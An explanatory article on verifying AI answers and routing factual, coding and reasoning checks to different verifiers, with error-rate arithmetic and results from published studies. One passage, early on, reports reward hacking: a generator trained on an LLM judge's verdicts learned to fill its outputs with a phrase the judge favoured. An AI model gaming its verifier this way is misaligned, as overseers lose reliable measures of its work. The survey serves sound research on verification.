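# Routing verification by task type: sending factual, coding and reasoning checks to different verifiers

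## What does it mean to verify an AI's answer?

Verifying an AI's answer means judging whether it is correct, usually without a person. The verifier can be a language model that reads the answer once, a model that first searches the web or runs code, or an ordinary program such as a test suite. A developer with several verifiers can use the same one every time, or can route by task type, which means choosing a verifier according to whether it will check a fact, a piece of code or a line of reasoning. Whether routing is worth the trouble has to be tested, and the result depends on what each verifier does and how one counts its mistakes.

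The model that writes the answer is the generator (some papers say "solver"). Whatever judges the answer is the verifier, including "LLM judges", which are large language models that grade or compare answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used an early form of this pairing in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a generator on maths word problems, drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong, and trained a verifier on the labels. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, the verifier ranked them, and the system returned the highest-ranked one.

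One use of a verdict is to pick the best of several answers, as that system did. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a test of LLM judges, also lists measuring how good a model is and training it. The effect of a mistaken verdict depends on the use. In measurement, it changes a model's score, but the ranking may stay the same if the mistakes affect all the models equally.

When a system selects one answer from many attempts, the verifier can limit the whole system's accuracy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Over thousands of attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems, but submitting its most common answer got only about 43% right.

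Verifier errors matter even more in training, because training makes whatever the verifier rewards more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrong acceptances that the generator can learn to trigger may wreck it. In one experiment they cover, an LLM judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock reasoning phrase. After the generator was trained on that judge's verdicts, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

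### Facts, code and reasoning

A factual claim is about the world, so checking it requires evidence from outside the sentence. To check a biography's statement that Marie Curie was born in 1867, a verifier needs a record of her birth year, or a memory of one.

Anyone can check how a piece of code behaves by running it, though only on the inputs they think to try. For example, a sorting function should turn the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3.

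A reasoning claim is a claim that one statement follows from others. For example, if Ann and Ben live in different houses in a row of three, Ann lives in the first, and Ben does not live next door to her, then Ben lives in the third. A verifier can check this inference using only the statements given.

Benchmarks group tasks somewhat differently. JudgeBench has four categories, with mathematics separate from reasoning. Its "knowledge" category consists of college-level multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, including physics and chemistry, where an answer can require calculation as well as recall. A judge's score on "knowledge" is therefore weak evidence of how well it would check dates in a biography.

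### Verifiers and the router

A single-pass check is a verdict from one call to a language model without tools. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* The model plays a teacher who receives a question and a student's answer, analyses the answer step by step, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) separates generative verifiers, which write out a rationale, from discriminative ones, which return only a score. Both are single-pass checks because each uses one call, even if the model reasons at great length within it.

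A tool-using verifier gathers outside evidence before it gives a verdict. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RewardAgent that does this in two ways. To check facts, an agent lists the points on which two answers disagree, writes search queries about those points, collects evidence and scores both answers. To check strict instructions such as a word limit, another agent writes a short Python script and runs it on the answer. By default, however, the factual agent takes its evidence from the language model's own memory rather than from a search, so we can learn little from results in that mode about the value of searching.

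A deterministic verifier is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input. Answer matchers compare a final answer with a reference, test suites run a program and inspect its output, and proof checkers such as Lean confirm that a formal proof establishes its stated theorem. Each needs its answer key, tests or formal statement in advance.

These programs can be wrong. A matcher that compares strings can reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Test suites tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect code. Even Lean certifies only the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. These programs also crash and time out, so *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of such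 verifiers, allows a third outcome besides pass and fail: no valid decision.

The router is the part of a system that decides which verifier or verifiers to call for a given item. In RewardAgent, the router is a language model that receives the user's instruction and a short description of each agent, then selects the agents to run. A system without a router follows a fixed policy, calling the same verifier or verifiers for every item. Misrouting means sending an item to one verifier when another available one would suit it better.

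### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects single answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Some papers give the true negative rate instead, which is one minus the FPR.

Someone who relies on the accepted answers wants a third number, precision: the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision depends on the generator as well as the verifier. If the generator is right with probability p, then

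precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Verifier gain, a measure that Lu and colleagues introduced, is precision minus p. It is the improvement from keeping only what the verifier accepts.

A verifier might accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it checks 100 answers from a generator that is right 60% of the time, it accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 54 out of 66, or about 82%, which is a gain of about 22 points over the generator's own accuracy. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the verifier accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. Precision rises to about 96%, but the gain is only about 6 points. The table also includes a weaker generator.

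| Generator accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 56% | 26 points | 76% |
| 60% | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 82% | 22 points | 82% |
| 90% | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 96% | 6 points | 88% |

So the same verifier gives a smaller gain on a stronger generator, measured in percentage points. With these rates, the gain peaks at about 27 points, for a generator that is right about 37% of the time, and shrinks on either side. Verifier accuracy, in the last column, rises as the gain falls, which is a good reason to distrust it as a measure. A verifier that accepted everything would be right on 90% of the strong generator's answers, compared with 88% for the one in the table, but would add nothing.

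The improvement can also be measured proportionally instead of in percentage points. Among accepted answers, the share of errors drops from 40% to 18% for the middling generator and from 10% to under 4% for the strong one. The strong generator's reduction is proportionally larger, and it may matter more where a single error has serious consequences.

Base rates affect factual checks in the same way. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests verifiers that flag invented references in papers. If 2% of references are invented, a rate the paper describes as realistic for publication venues, the best independent verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a precision of only about 16%, so roughly five in six of its flags would fall on genuine references.

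A verifier's two rates change with the generator, although the worked example generously assumes they stay fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B check maths solutions from generators of different strength. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, whose mistakes sat inside coherent arguments. If the last row of the table used the corresponding 83% false positive rate, with everything else unchanged, the gain would shrink from 6 points to less than 1.

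Verifiers that are fixed programs show the same pattern. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, so a false positive rate measured on an older model is a poor guide to the rate on a newer one.

Verifier gain also assumes that the generator can keep trying until the verifier accepts something. With a limited number of attempts, some questions end with no accepted answer. Iyengar derives the chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts, when the system picks at random among the accepted ones:

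success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here, *s* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, which is 66% for the middling generator above. One attempt gives 54% correct answers, which is worse than the 60% from using no verifier. Two attempts give 72% and three give 79%, but more attempts can't raise the figure above 82%. This arithmetic treats every question as equally hard. Real generators fail repeatedly on the same questions, so real systems improve more slowly with extra attempts.

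The loss that the formula predicts on a single attempt also occurs in practice. Iyengar used an LLM verifier to filter the output of a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, the share resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the verifier rejected working fixes and the agent had no second try.

### Choosing between two answers

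Many studies test a verifier by having it choose the better of two answers, rather than judge whether an answer is correct. One answer in each pair is already labelled better, and agreement is the share of pairs in which the verifier chooses that answer. Guessing gives about 50% agreement.

Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from judging whether a single answer is correct, and scores on it do not convert into true and false positive rates. Suppose a verifier gives every wrong answer 8 out of 10 and every right answer 9, and the system accepts anything above 7. The verifier ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but the system still accepts all the wrong answers. JudgeBench also pairs one right answer with one wrong answer, so the verifier can assume that one of them is right. That assumption often fails in real use, where a generator may well produce two wrong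 answers.

The judging format alone can greatly change the result. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chat responses. When it scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 60% of the pairs tied, and agreement with the reference labels was 60.5%, counting ties as half. When it compared the two responses directly, ties fell to 4% and agreement rose to 80.6%. The reference labels were general quality scores, so the result is not direct evidence about judging correctness.

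Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found the same tendency on code and competition maths, where answers are right or wrong. Models that chose among their own solutions by comparing pairs did up to 10% better than models that scored each solution alone. They attribute this to scores given in isolation lacking a common scale. However, comparison cannot simply replace judging a single answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which has models grade individual student solutions, points out that grading and educational feedback require an absolute judgment.

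Agreement figures also depend on how ties are counted. Suppose the verifier from the worked example judges both answers in each pair separately, with independent errors. It accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one on 63% of pairs, does the reverse on 3%, and gives both the same verdict on the other 34%. Its agreement is then 80% if a tie earns half a point, 63% if a tie counts as a failure, and 95% if ties are left out. *Euston* (2026) reports a model that looks for the corrupted member in pairs of mathematical statements. It scores 84.1% on the pairs where it picks one, and 64.0% over all pairs when ties earn half a point.

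Answer order also matters, because LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Tan and colleagues therefore run each pair twice with the order swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. This is a sensible precaution, but it lowers the score expected from chance. A judge that guesses at random each time gets both orders right on only 25% of pairs, the chance level that *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) gives for its own two-order test. A judge that always picks the first answer gets no pairs right. JudgeBench, however, draws its line for random guessing at 50%. PandaLM, a judge built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scored 13% on the benchmark.

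## Why might different kinds of claim need different checks?

The argument for matching the verifier to the type of claim has three premises:

1. The evidence that settles a claim lies in different places: in the world for a fact, in a program's behaviour for code, and in the argument itself for reasoning.
2. Some answers are easier to check than to produce, such as a filled-in Sudoku, whereas checking a recalled fact takes the same knowledge as stating it.
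3. A model that lacks a fact when it writes an answer usually lacks it when it checks one.

If these premises are true, a single-pass check should help with much reasoning, because the problem contains everything the verifier needs, but should add little on facts. A router would then send factual claims to a verifier that can search, and code to one that can run it. The premises are roughly right for simple cases, but each has exceptions that matter for routing.

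### Where the evidence lies

The first premise establishes only which tools could help with a claim, not whether the claim needs them. A model may remember a person's birth year, and may spot a bug in a function by reading it.

Preparation can also make a claim easier to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that anyone with the answer key can check a competition maths answer at a glance, and that good test cases spare a reviewer the tedium of reading code. A reasoning problem with an answer key needs only an answer matcher, while one without a key needs a verifier that can follow the argument. So the best verifier for a claim depends on what somebody has prepared as well as on the claim's type.

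### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

A Sudoku takes many attempts to solve, but a finished grid is trivial to check. Wei contrasts this with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes about as much work as solving, and with an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write.

How much work checking saves does not depend simply on whether a task involves facts or reasoning. Checking the long sum takes as much work as doing it, even though the task is pure reasoning. Checking saves a great deal of work on BrowseComp, a set of factual questions whose answers are hard to find online. Finding an answer can mean browsing hundreds of websites, but anyone who already has a candidate can search for it directly and see whether it fits the question. A verifier needs a search tool to do this.

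Computer scientists have a more formal version of the idea. In the logic puzzle 3SAT, the solver assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause in a formula is true. Eight variables have 256 possible assignments, but checking one assignment against eight clauses of three terms each requires looking at no more than 24 terms. Each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, while the work of checking one grows only in proportion to the formula's length.

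Nobody has proved that solving such problems has to be much harder than checking them. This is the P versus NP question, which *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) ranks as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Many researchers assumed that 3SAT takes exponential time, but OpenAI refuted this in October 2026 with a faster algorithm (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). In practice, solving is still much harder than checking. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

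An answer that is easy for an algorithm to check may still be hard for a language model to check. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes an experiment on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The models were no better at checking colourings than at producing them. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) reports that models also struggled to tell whether course timetables respected time and capacity limits. Both results are too old to show how well current models check plans, but they show that a model won't necessarily check answers well just because checking is easier in theory.

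*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the advantage models could use. It tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question, judged them, and kept those it rated well. The paper's "generation-verification gap", which is similar to verifier gain, is how much more accurate the kept answers are than the full set.

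Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from checking their own answers to 288 four-by-four Sudokus, while the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9% to 26%. Most models gained from checking their own answers to school maths problems, even though checking saves less work over solving in maths than in Sudoku. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included examples of people checking maths, but not Sudokus.

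Another reason is that verifiers often ignore the shortcut and solve the problem again. Zhou and colleagues describe a question in which Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball into hers. A small model correctly answered that the probability of the bags ending up with the same contents is 1/3. GPT-4o, acting as verifier, solved the problem itself, got 1/5, and rejected the correct answer. A verifier that works this way has to be able to solve the problem, even if the answer is easy to check in principle.

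### Can a model check a fact it cannot state?

Song and colleagues also tested trivia, using 3,610 items from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 14% and 41% correctly, and having each model filter its own answers changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, as the third premise implies. The comparison with Sudoku is not quite fair, however, because the models reasoned in writing about the Sudokus, whereas the trivia figures come from a quick estimate of how likely each answer was to be correct.

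More recent evidence is less favourable to the premise. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the invented ones much faster than the ability to recognise them. This makes sense, since recognising a fact takes only a yes or no, while stating it means producing the exact name.

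Larger commercial models behaved the same way on real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they offered it scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

The size of this advantage depended on how much people had written about the fact. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could usually both state and recognise well-covered facts, such as recent share prices. They could do neither for the most obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers. Checking from memory helped most with facts between these extremes. A router might therefore do better to choose a verifier based on how obscure a fact is than to send every fact to the same one.

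These results may conflict with the trivia results less than they seem to. The researchers supplied the wrong scores, which were corrupted versions of real ones. The trivia models judged their own mistakes, and a model that has written a wrong answer presumably found it plausible. A model may be unable to catch its own factual errors but still catch many that it didn't make.

Models have trouble verifying even well-known facts once those facts change. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated one, their models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than a random song from the top ten. Giving the models more time to reason did not improve their overall accuracy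 as verifiers.

### Which tasks gain from a single-pass check?

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of task types, testing 37 open models on nine benchmarks. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions and judged answers, without tools. The comparison between tasks uses the 21 models that had training beyond text prediction.

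| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | Logic puzzles with 2 to 8 variables | 1,000 | Higher |
| Sudoku | Nine-by-nine grids with 12 blanks | 1,000 | Higher |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 1,319 | Higher |
| AIME | Competition maths | 963 | Higher |
| Matrix multiplication | Products of two four-by-four matrices | 1,000 | Lower |
| CSQA | Commonsense questions | 2,442 | Lower |
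| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 198 | Lower |
| MMLU (STEM) | Exam questions in science and maths | 316 | Lower |
| MMLU (Social Sciences) | Exam questions in social science | 308 | Lower |

The four benchmarks marked "higher" had larger gains whether a model checked its own answers, answers from its own model family, or answers from other families. The paper shows these gains only in plots, so the grouping is more reliable than any estimate of how much the gains differ.

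Lu and colleagues explain the grouping by the knowledge each task requires. Checking a commonsense or science answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it, while a maths or logic answer can be easier to check. Matrix multiplication is pure calculation, yet it falls in the lower group, and checking a small matrix product takes about as much arithmetic as computing it. The grouping may therefore depend on how much work checking saves, rather than on whether the task is about facts.

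The answer format may also explain part of the grouping. CSQA, GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, and the other benchmarks are not. Suppose a verifier checks a four-option question by solving it again, and both it and the generator get it wrong. If each picks at random among the three wrong options, they will agree a third of the time, and the verifier will accept the wrong answer. Two wrong answers to an open-ended maths problem are much less likely to match. This could account for some of the weakness on "knowledge", but it can't explain the result for matrix multiplication.

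The AIME set includes competition problems going back to 1983, and Lu and colleagues suggest that some of the models may have been trained on similar ones.

Verifier gain can also overstate how much a verifier helps, because it pools the answers to all the questions. Suppose a generator always gets an easy question right and a hard one wrong, and the verifier accepts only the easy question's answers. Every accepted answer is correct, so the gain is 50 points, but no number of retries will fix the hard question. To test whether this matters in practice, Lu and colleagues let 12 generators try each problem up to ten times, with each of 12 verifiers deciding when to stop. The actual improvements tracked the predicted ones, so the measure seems to rank generator-verifier pairs sensibly.

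None of the study's verifiers could search the web or run code, and none of its nine benchmarks involved programming. The study gives good reason to think that single-pass checks are weak on knowledge questions, but it does not show whether searching would do better or whether code needs a verifier that can run it.

### Similar models accept each other's mistakes

The gains from verification depended on the verifier model as well as the task. Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model checked itself, somewhat larger gains when the verifier was another model from the same family, and the largest when it came from a different family.

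They then measured how similar the models' answers were by turning each written solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared these lists for 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. In both groups, the verifier tended to accept more of the generator's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. For pairs from different families, greater similarity was also associated with lower verifier gain. A second measure, based on how predictable the generator's text was to the verifier, gave similar results.

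Model family names are only a rough guide to similarity. The four "DeepSeek" models in the study, for example, are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already do so while answering. A keyword search found phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that a useful check followed, but the difference is large. Song and colleagues found that self-checking removed a larger share of errors in larger models, perhaps because they used older models that weren't trained to check while answering.

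Some of the advantage of mixing model families may come from differences in strength. When a strong model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot. Still, a developer with only single-pass checks could reasonably start by choosing a verifier unlike the generator. If a system combines verdicts from several verifiers, it also matters whether they make the same mistakes.

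### Difficulty and generator strength

The difficulty of the question and the capability of the generator may matter at least as much as task type. Zhou and colleagues studied both factors using GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model both generated and verified answers, without tools. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 questions in maths, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered every question 64 times, and the researchers measured a question's difficulty by the average success rate across models. The verifiers then judged a sample of eight answers per generator and question, half of them correct where possible.

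Verifiers accepted a larger share of right answers on easier questions. Difficulty had no consistent effect on the share of wrong answers they rejected. That share depended much more on which model wrote the answer. For example, Qwen2.5-72B had trouble spotting a strong model's maths errors. Both patterns appeared in maths, knowledge and reasoning.

These differences can change which generator is worth using. On 181 maths problems that models solved 70–80% of the time, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

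A stronger verifier did not always help. GPT-4o had its largest advantage over Qwen2.5-7B on questions of medium difficulty when the generator was weak or middling. Neither verifier added more than about 10 points on very easy or very hard questions, or at any difficulty when the generator was strong.

Routing by type alone treats a small model's answer to an easy math problem the same way as a strong model's answer to a hard one. This is a problem because a single-pass check is much more likely to catch a mistake in the small model's answer.

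Task type still made some difference. Filtering by GPT-4o narrowed the gap between weak and strong generators by over 30% for most pairs of models, and by 40–50% on knowledge questions. This seems at odds with the low gains on knowledge that Lu and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o had learned facts that the weaker generators had not. If so, some factual errors need a verifier with more knowledge, not necessarily one that can search.

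### The same questions under two labels

All these comparisons rely on benchmark labels, which are crude. Lu and colleagues classify GPQA as specialised knowledge, while Zhou and colleagues classify the same 198 questions as reasoning because they take several steps to answer. Both descriptions are fair, since a chemistry question might require a student to remember a constant and then use it in a long calculation. The student could make a mistake in either step.

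A router that uses only the task label could easily choose the wrong verifier for a question that requires both recalling a constant and doing a calculation. Searching could correct a misremembered constant but would probably miss a calculation error. Redoing the calculation would catch that error but leave the wrong constant uncorrected.

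## How does a system decide which verifier to use?

The simplest method is a fixed rule for each type of task. The Qwen Team (2026) took this approach to rewards for coding models in *The Verification Horizon*, using test suites for general programming, written grading criteria for web interfaces, the users for real-world tasks, and an automated agent for long tasks. This works when the developer already knows the type of each item, as with a training set they assembled themselves.

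A system that checks answers to whatever its users ask has no such labels, so a router has to choose a check for each item. The easiest way to build a router is to prompt a general language model, which takes no training data. Developers can also train a router to weigh accuracy against cost. Prompted routers differ mainly in what information the model is given before it chooses. This may be only the user's instruction, or it may also include the answers or the results of checks it has already run.

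### Where the idea came from

Researchers were already giving verifiers a choice of tools in 2023. In *CRITIC* (2023), a model drafts an answer, criticises it using external tools, and revises it until it finds no more faults or reaches the maximum number of rounds. The method needs worked examples in the prompt but no training. *FacTool* (2023) applied a single procedure to question answering, code, maths and literature reviews. It extracted the claims, wrote queries, sent them to tools, collected the evidence and judged each claim. The tools included Google Search, Google Scholar and a code interpreter.

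Themis, the system in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023), is the closest of these to a modern router. It is a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Before scoring, it writes down which tool to use, such as a calculator for a sum or a search engine for an explanation of supply-side economics.

In a later comparison, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues ran Themis on their own pairs of answers and got 48.0% to 49.5% agreement, no better than guessing. The test put Themis at a disadvantage because its code tool expects unit tests, which ordinary answer pairs don't include. The researchers also could not rule out mistakes in their own setup.

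### Routing from the instruction alone

RewardAgent's router receives the user's instruction but not the responses. It should select a constraint check if the instruction sets requirements such as a length, a format or certain keywords, and a factuality check if a response might make claims about the world. It can select either check, both or neither.

The router has verifiers only for factuality and instruction-following, so it never has to choose between searching for a fact, testing a program and checking a proof. Its results show how well a model can match checks to instructions, but they provide little evidence of how well it would choose among those three.

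RewardAgent then adds up the scores:

reward = λ × (preference score) + Σ wᵢ × (score from verifier i)

The preference score comes from ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model that reflects which answers people tend to like. The sum covers only the verifiers that the router selected. Peng and colleagues set the weights λ and wᵢ all to 1. The constraint verifier's score is the share of constraints that the answer meets, and the factuality verifier scores each answer from 0 to 1.

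Suppose a user asks for a biography of Marie Curie in under 100 words. One answer is polished but runs to 140 words, and its preference score is 0.7. The other is plain, has 90 words and scores 0.5. Both are factually correct, so each gets 1 from the factuality verifier. The constraint verifier gives the long answer 0 and the short one 1, so the short answer wins by 2.5 to 1.7. If the router had left out the constraint check, the long answer would have won by 1.7 to 1.5.

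Selecting too many verifiers can also do harm, because an unnecessary check is still added to the sum at full weight, and noise in its score can overturn a correct preference.

### What routing errors cost

Peng and colleagues measured how much routing errors hurt results on three sets of answer pairs. They took the chat questions from RM-Bench and the knowledge questions from JudgeBench, since both include pairs that differ in factual correctness. They built the third set, IFBench, which has 444 pairs. In each pair, one answer meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one.

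The RewardAgent paper tested two versions of the system. One used GPT-4o mini throughout. The other used Llama3-8B for everything except the constraint checks, which used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small coding model. The oracle routing test bypassed the router and always ran the factuality verifier on RM-Bench and JudgeBench and the constraint verifier on IFBench. Another test replaced each verifier with a single call in which the same language model scored the answer directly.

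| Model | Setting | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Router chooses | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Oracle routing | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Factuality verifier replaced | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Constraint verifier replaced | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Both replaced | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Router chooses | 66.4% | 52.9% | 66.9% |
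| Llama3-8B | Oracle routing | 79.5% | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Factuality verifier replaced | 51.9% | 51.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Constraint verifier replaced | 58.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| Llama3-8B | Both replaced | 44.8% | 55.5% | 57.2% |

With GPT-4o mini, routing errors lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on each benchmark. With Llama3-8B, they lowered scores by 13 points on RM-Bench and 20 on JudgeBench, but by less than 2 on IFBench. A small model can presumably spot a word limit in an instruction easily, but deciding whether a future answer will contain factual claims takes more judgment.

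The losses can also be compared with the improvement the verifiers could have added. On RM-Bench with GPT-4o mini, agreement rises 21.3 points, from 55.4% with both verifiers replaced to 76.7% with oracle routing. The router achieved 17.7 of those points, or 83%. It also achieved 83% of the possible improvement on JudgeBench, and 89% on IFBench. The Llama3-8B router achieved 86% of the possible improvement on IFBench and 62% on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench it achieved none, and the full system did slightly worse than the one with both verifiers replaced.

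Unnecessary constraint checks may explain part of this. Replacing the constraint verifier raised agreement on JudgeBench from 52.9% to 57.5% with Llama3-8B, and on RM-Bench from 73.1% to 74.7% with GPT-4o mini. But the same change lowered the Llama3-8B version's score on RM-Bench by 8 points, so unnecessary checks can't fully explain it.

With oracle routing, the Llama3-8B version beat the GPT-4o mini version on both factual benchmarks, even though Llama3-8B is a far worse judge on its own. Peng and colleagues do not explain this result, and it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 20-point gap.

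The name "oracle" also overstates the reference case. It chooses one verifier per benchmark, not one per item, so anyone who knows what kind of question is coming could follow the same fixed policy. It beat the router in all six comparisons. A router that chose perfectly for each item might beat both, but the experiment did not include one.

### Do better verdicts lead to better answers?

To test whether agreement on answer pairs improves what a system produces, Peng and colleagues had Llama3-8B and GPT-4o each write 32 answers to each of 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA and to each instruction in IFEval and CELLO, two collections of instructions with constraints. Picking the best answer with RewardAgent gave better results than using ArmoRM alone, and oracle routing gave better results still. This held for both generators, although Peng and colleagues plotted the results without giving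 exact figures.

They also used RewardAgent to choose training data for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions. RewardAgent scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction became a training pair.

| Test | Before preference training | Pairs chosen by ArmoRM | Pairs chosen by RewardAgent |
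|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices made the model worse at trivia than it had been at the start. Training on RewardAgent's choices did not, and it improved instruction-following more. RewardAgent's advantage was less consistent when the pairs came from UltraFeedback, an existing collection of answers by various models. Its choices led to better trivia scores than ArmoRM's (55.1 against 52.5) but slightly worse scores on TruthfulQA and CELLO.

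The training runs used the Llama3-8B version, whose router did badly on JudgeBench. Verifiers can evidently improve training data even when a router often misuses them. Nobody ran the training with oracle routing, so we don't know how much better the data could have been.

### Routing from the answers, with a fallback

An instruction doesn't always show what the answer will contain. A question about the gold standard might lead to a page of history or a calculation of exchange rates. Findeis and colleagues' Evaluation Agent therefore uses the answers as well as the instruction to choose its tools. Like RewardAgent, it picks the better of two answers, but its tools are a fact-checker that searches the web, a code checker and a maths checker.

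The process has three steps:

1. A language model fills in a form about each answer. For the fact-checker, the form asks whether the answer contains facts that a search could check, whether it reads like an encyclopedia article, whether it solves a maths problem, whether it gives a word count, and how likely a search is to help, on a scale from 0 to 5. The code checker has one question, which is whether running code might help. The maths checker also has one, about whether the answer involves arithmetic worth checking.
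2. Ordinary program logic turns the form into a decision about each tool. The system then runs the selected tools once on each answer.
3. A language model reads both answers and the tools' findings, and picks the better answer.

If no tool fits, the system falls back on an ordinary LLM judge. If a tool fits only one of the two answers, the system chooses at random between the tools and the judge.

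The fallback is meant to protect the system on questions that its tools cannot help with. Findeis and colleagues tested this on 1,554 ordinary chat and safety pairs from RewardBench, a collection of judging tasks, and the system used the fallback for 73.9% of them. On the three datasets that matched its tools, it used the fallback for 0.2% of programming pairs, 0.3% of maths pairs and 2.2% of long factual pairs. The router therefore usually recognised when some tool applied, but these figures don't measure whether it picked the right one.

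Adding the tools lowered agreement on the chat and safety pairs by at most about 2 points, whichever judge served as the fallback. The tools ran on only about a quarter of these pairs, and the rest received the judge's usual verdict, so a 2-point loss overall implies a loss of nearly 8 points on the pairs where the tools ran. The fallback limits the loss by keeping most unsuitable items away from the tools, so a system that receives more borderline items could lose more.

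Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the chat and safety pairs that the system had judged wrongly after using tools. In 9 of them, it had chosen the wrong tool. In 18, the verdict was wrong with or without tools, and 6 of those 18 also involved an unsuitable tool. It is unclear whether the 9 include these 6, so poor tool choice contributed to between 9 and 15 of the 30 failures. Better routing would not have been enough to fix many of the others, because neither the tools nor the judge identified the better answer.

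In a typical wrong choice, the request was dangerous and the better answer was a refusal, but the system fact-checked both answers and preferred the one with more accurate facts. None of the three tools deals with safety, so the router should have fallen back on the judge. Nearly half of the 1,554 pairs were about safety, and Findeis and colleagues suggest adding a tool for them. They also advise developers to keep each tool's domain narrow, because every new tool is another chance to intervene unnecessarily.

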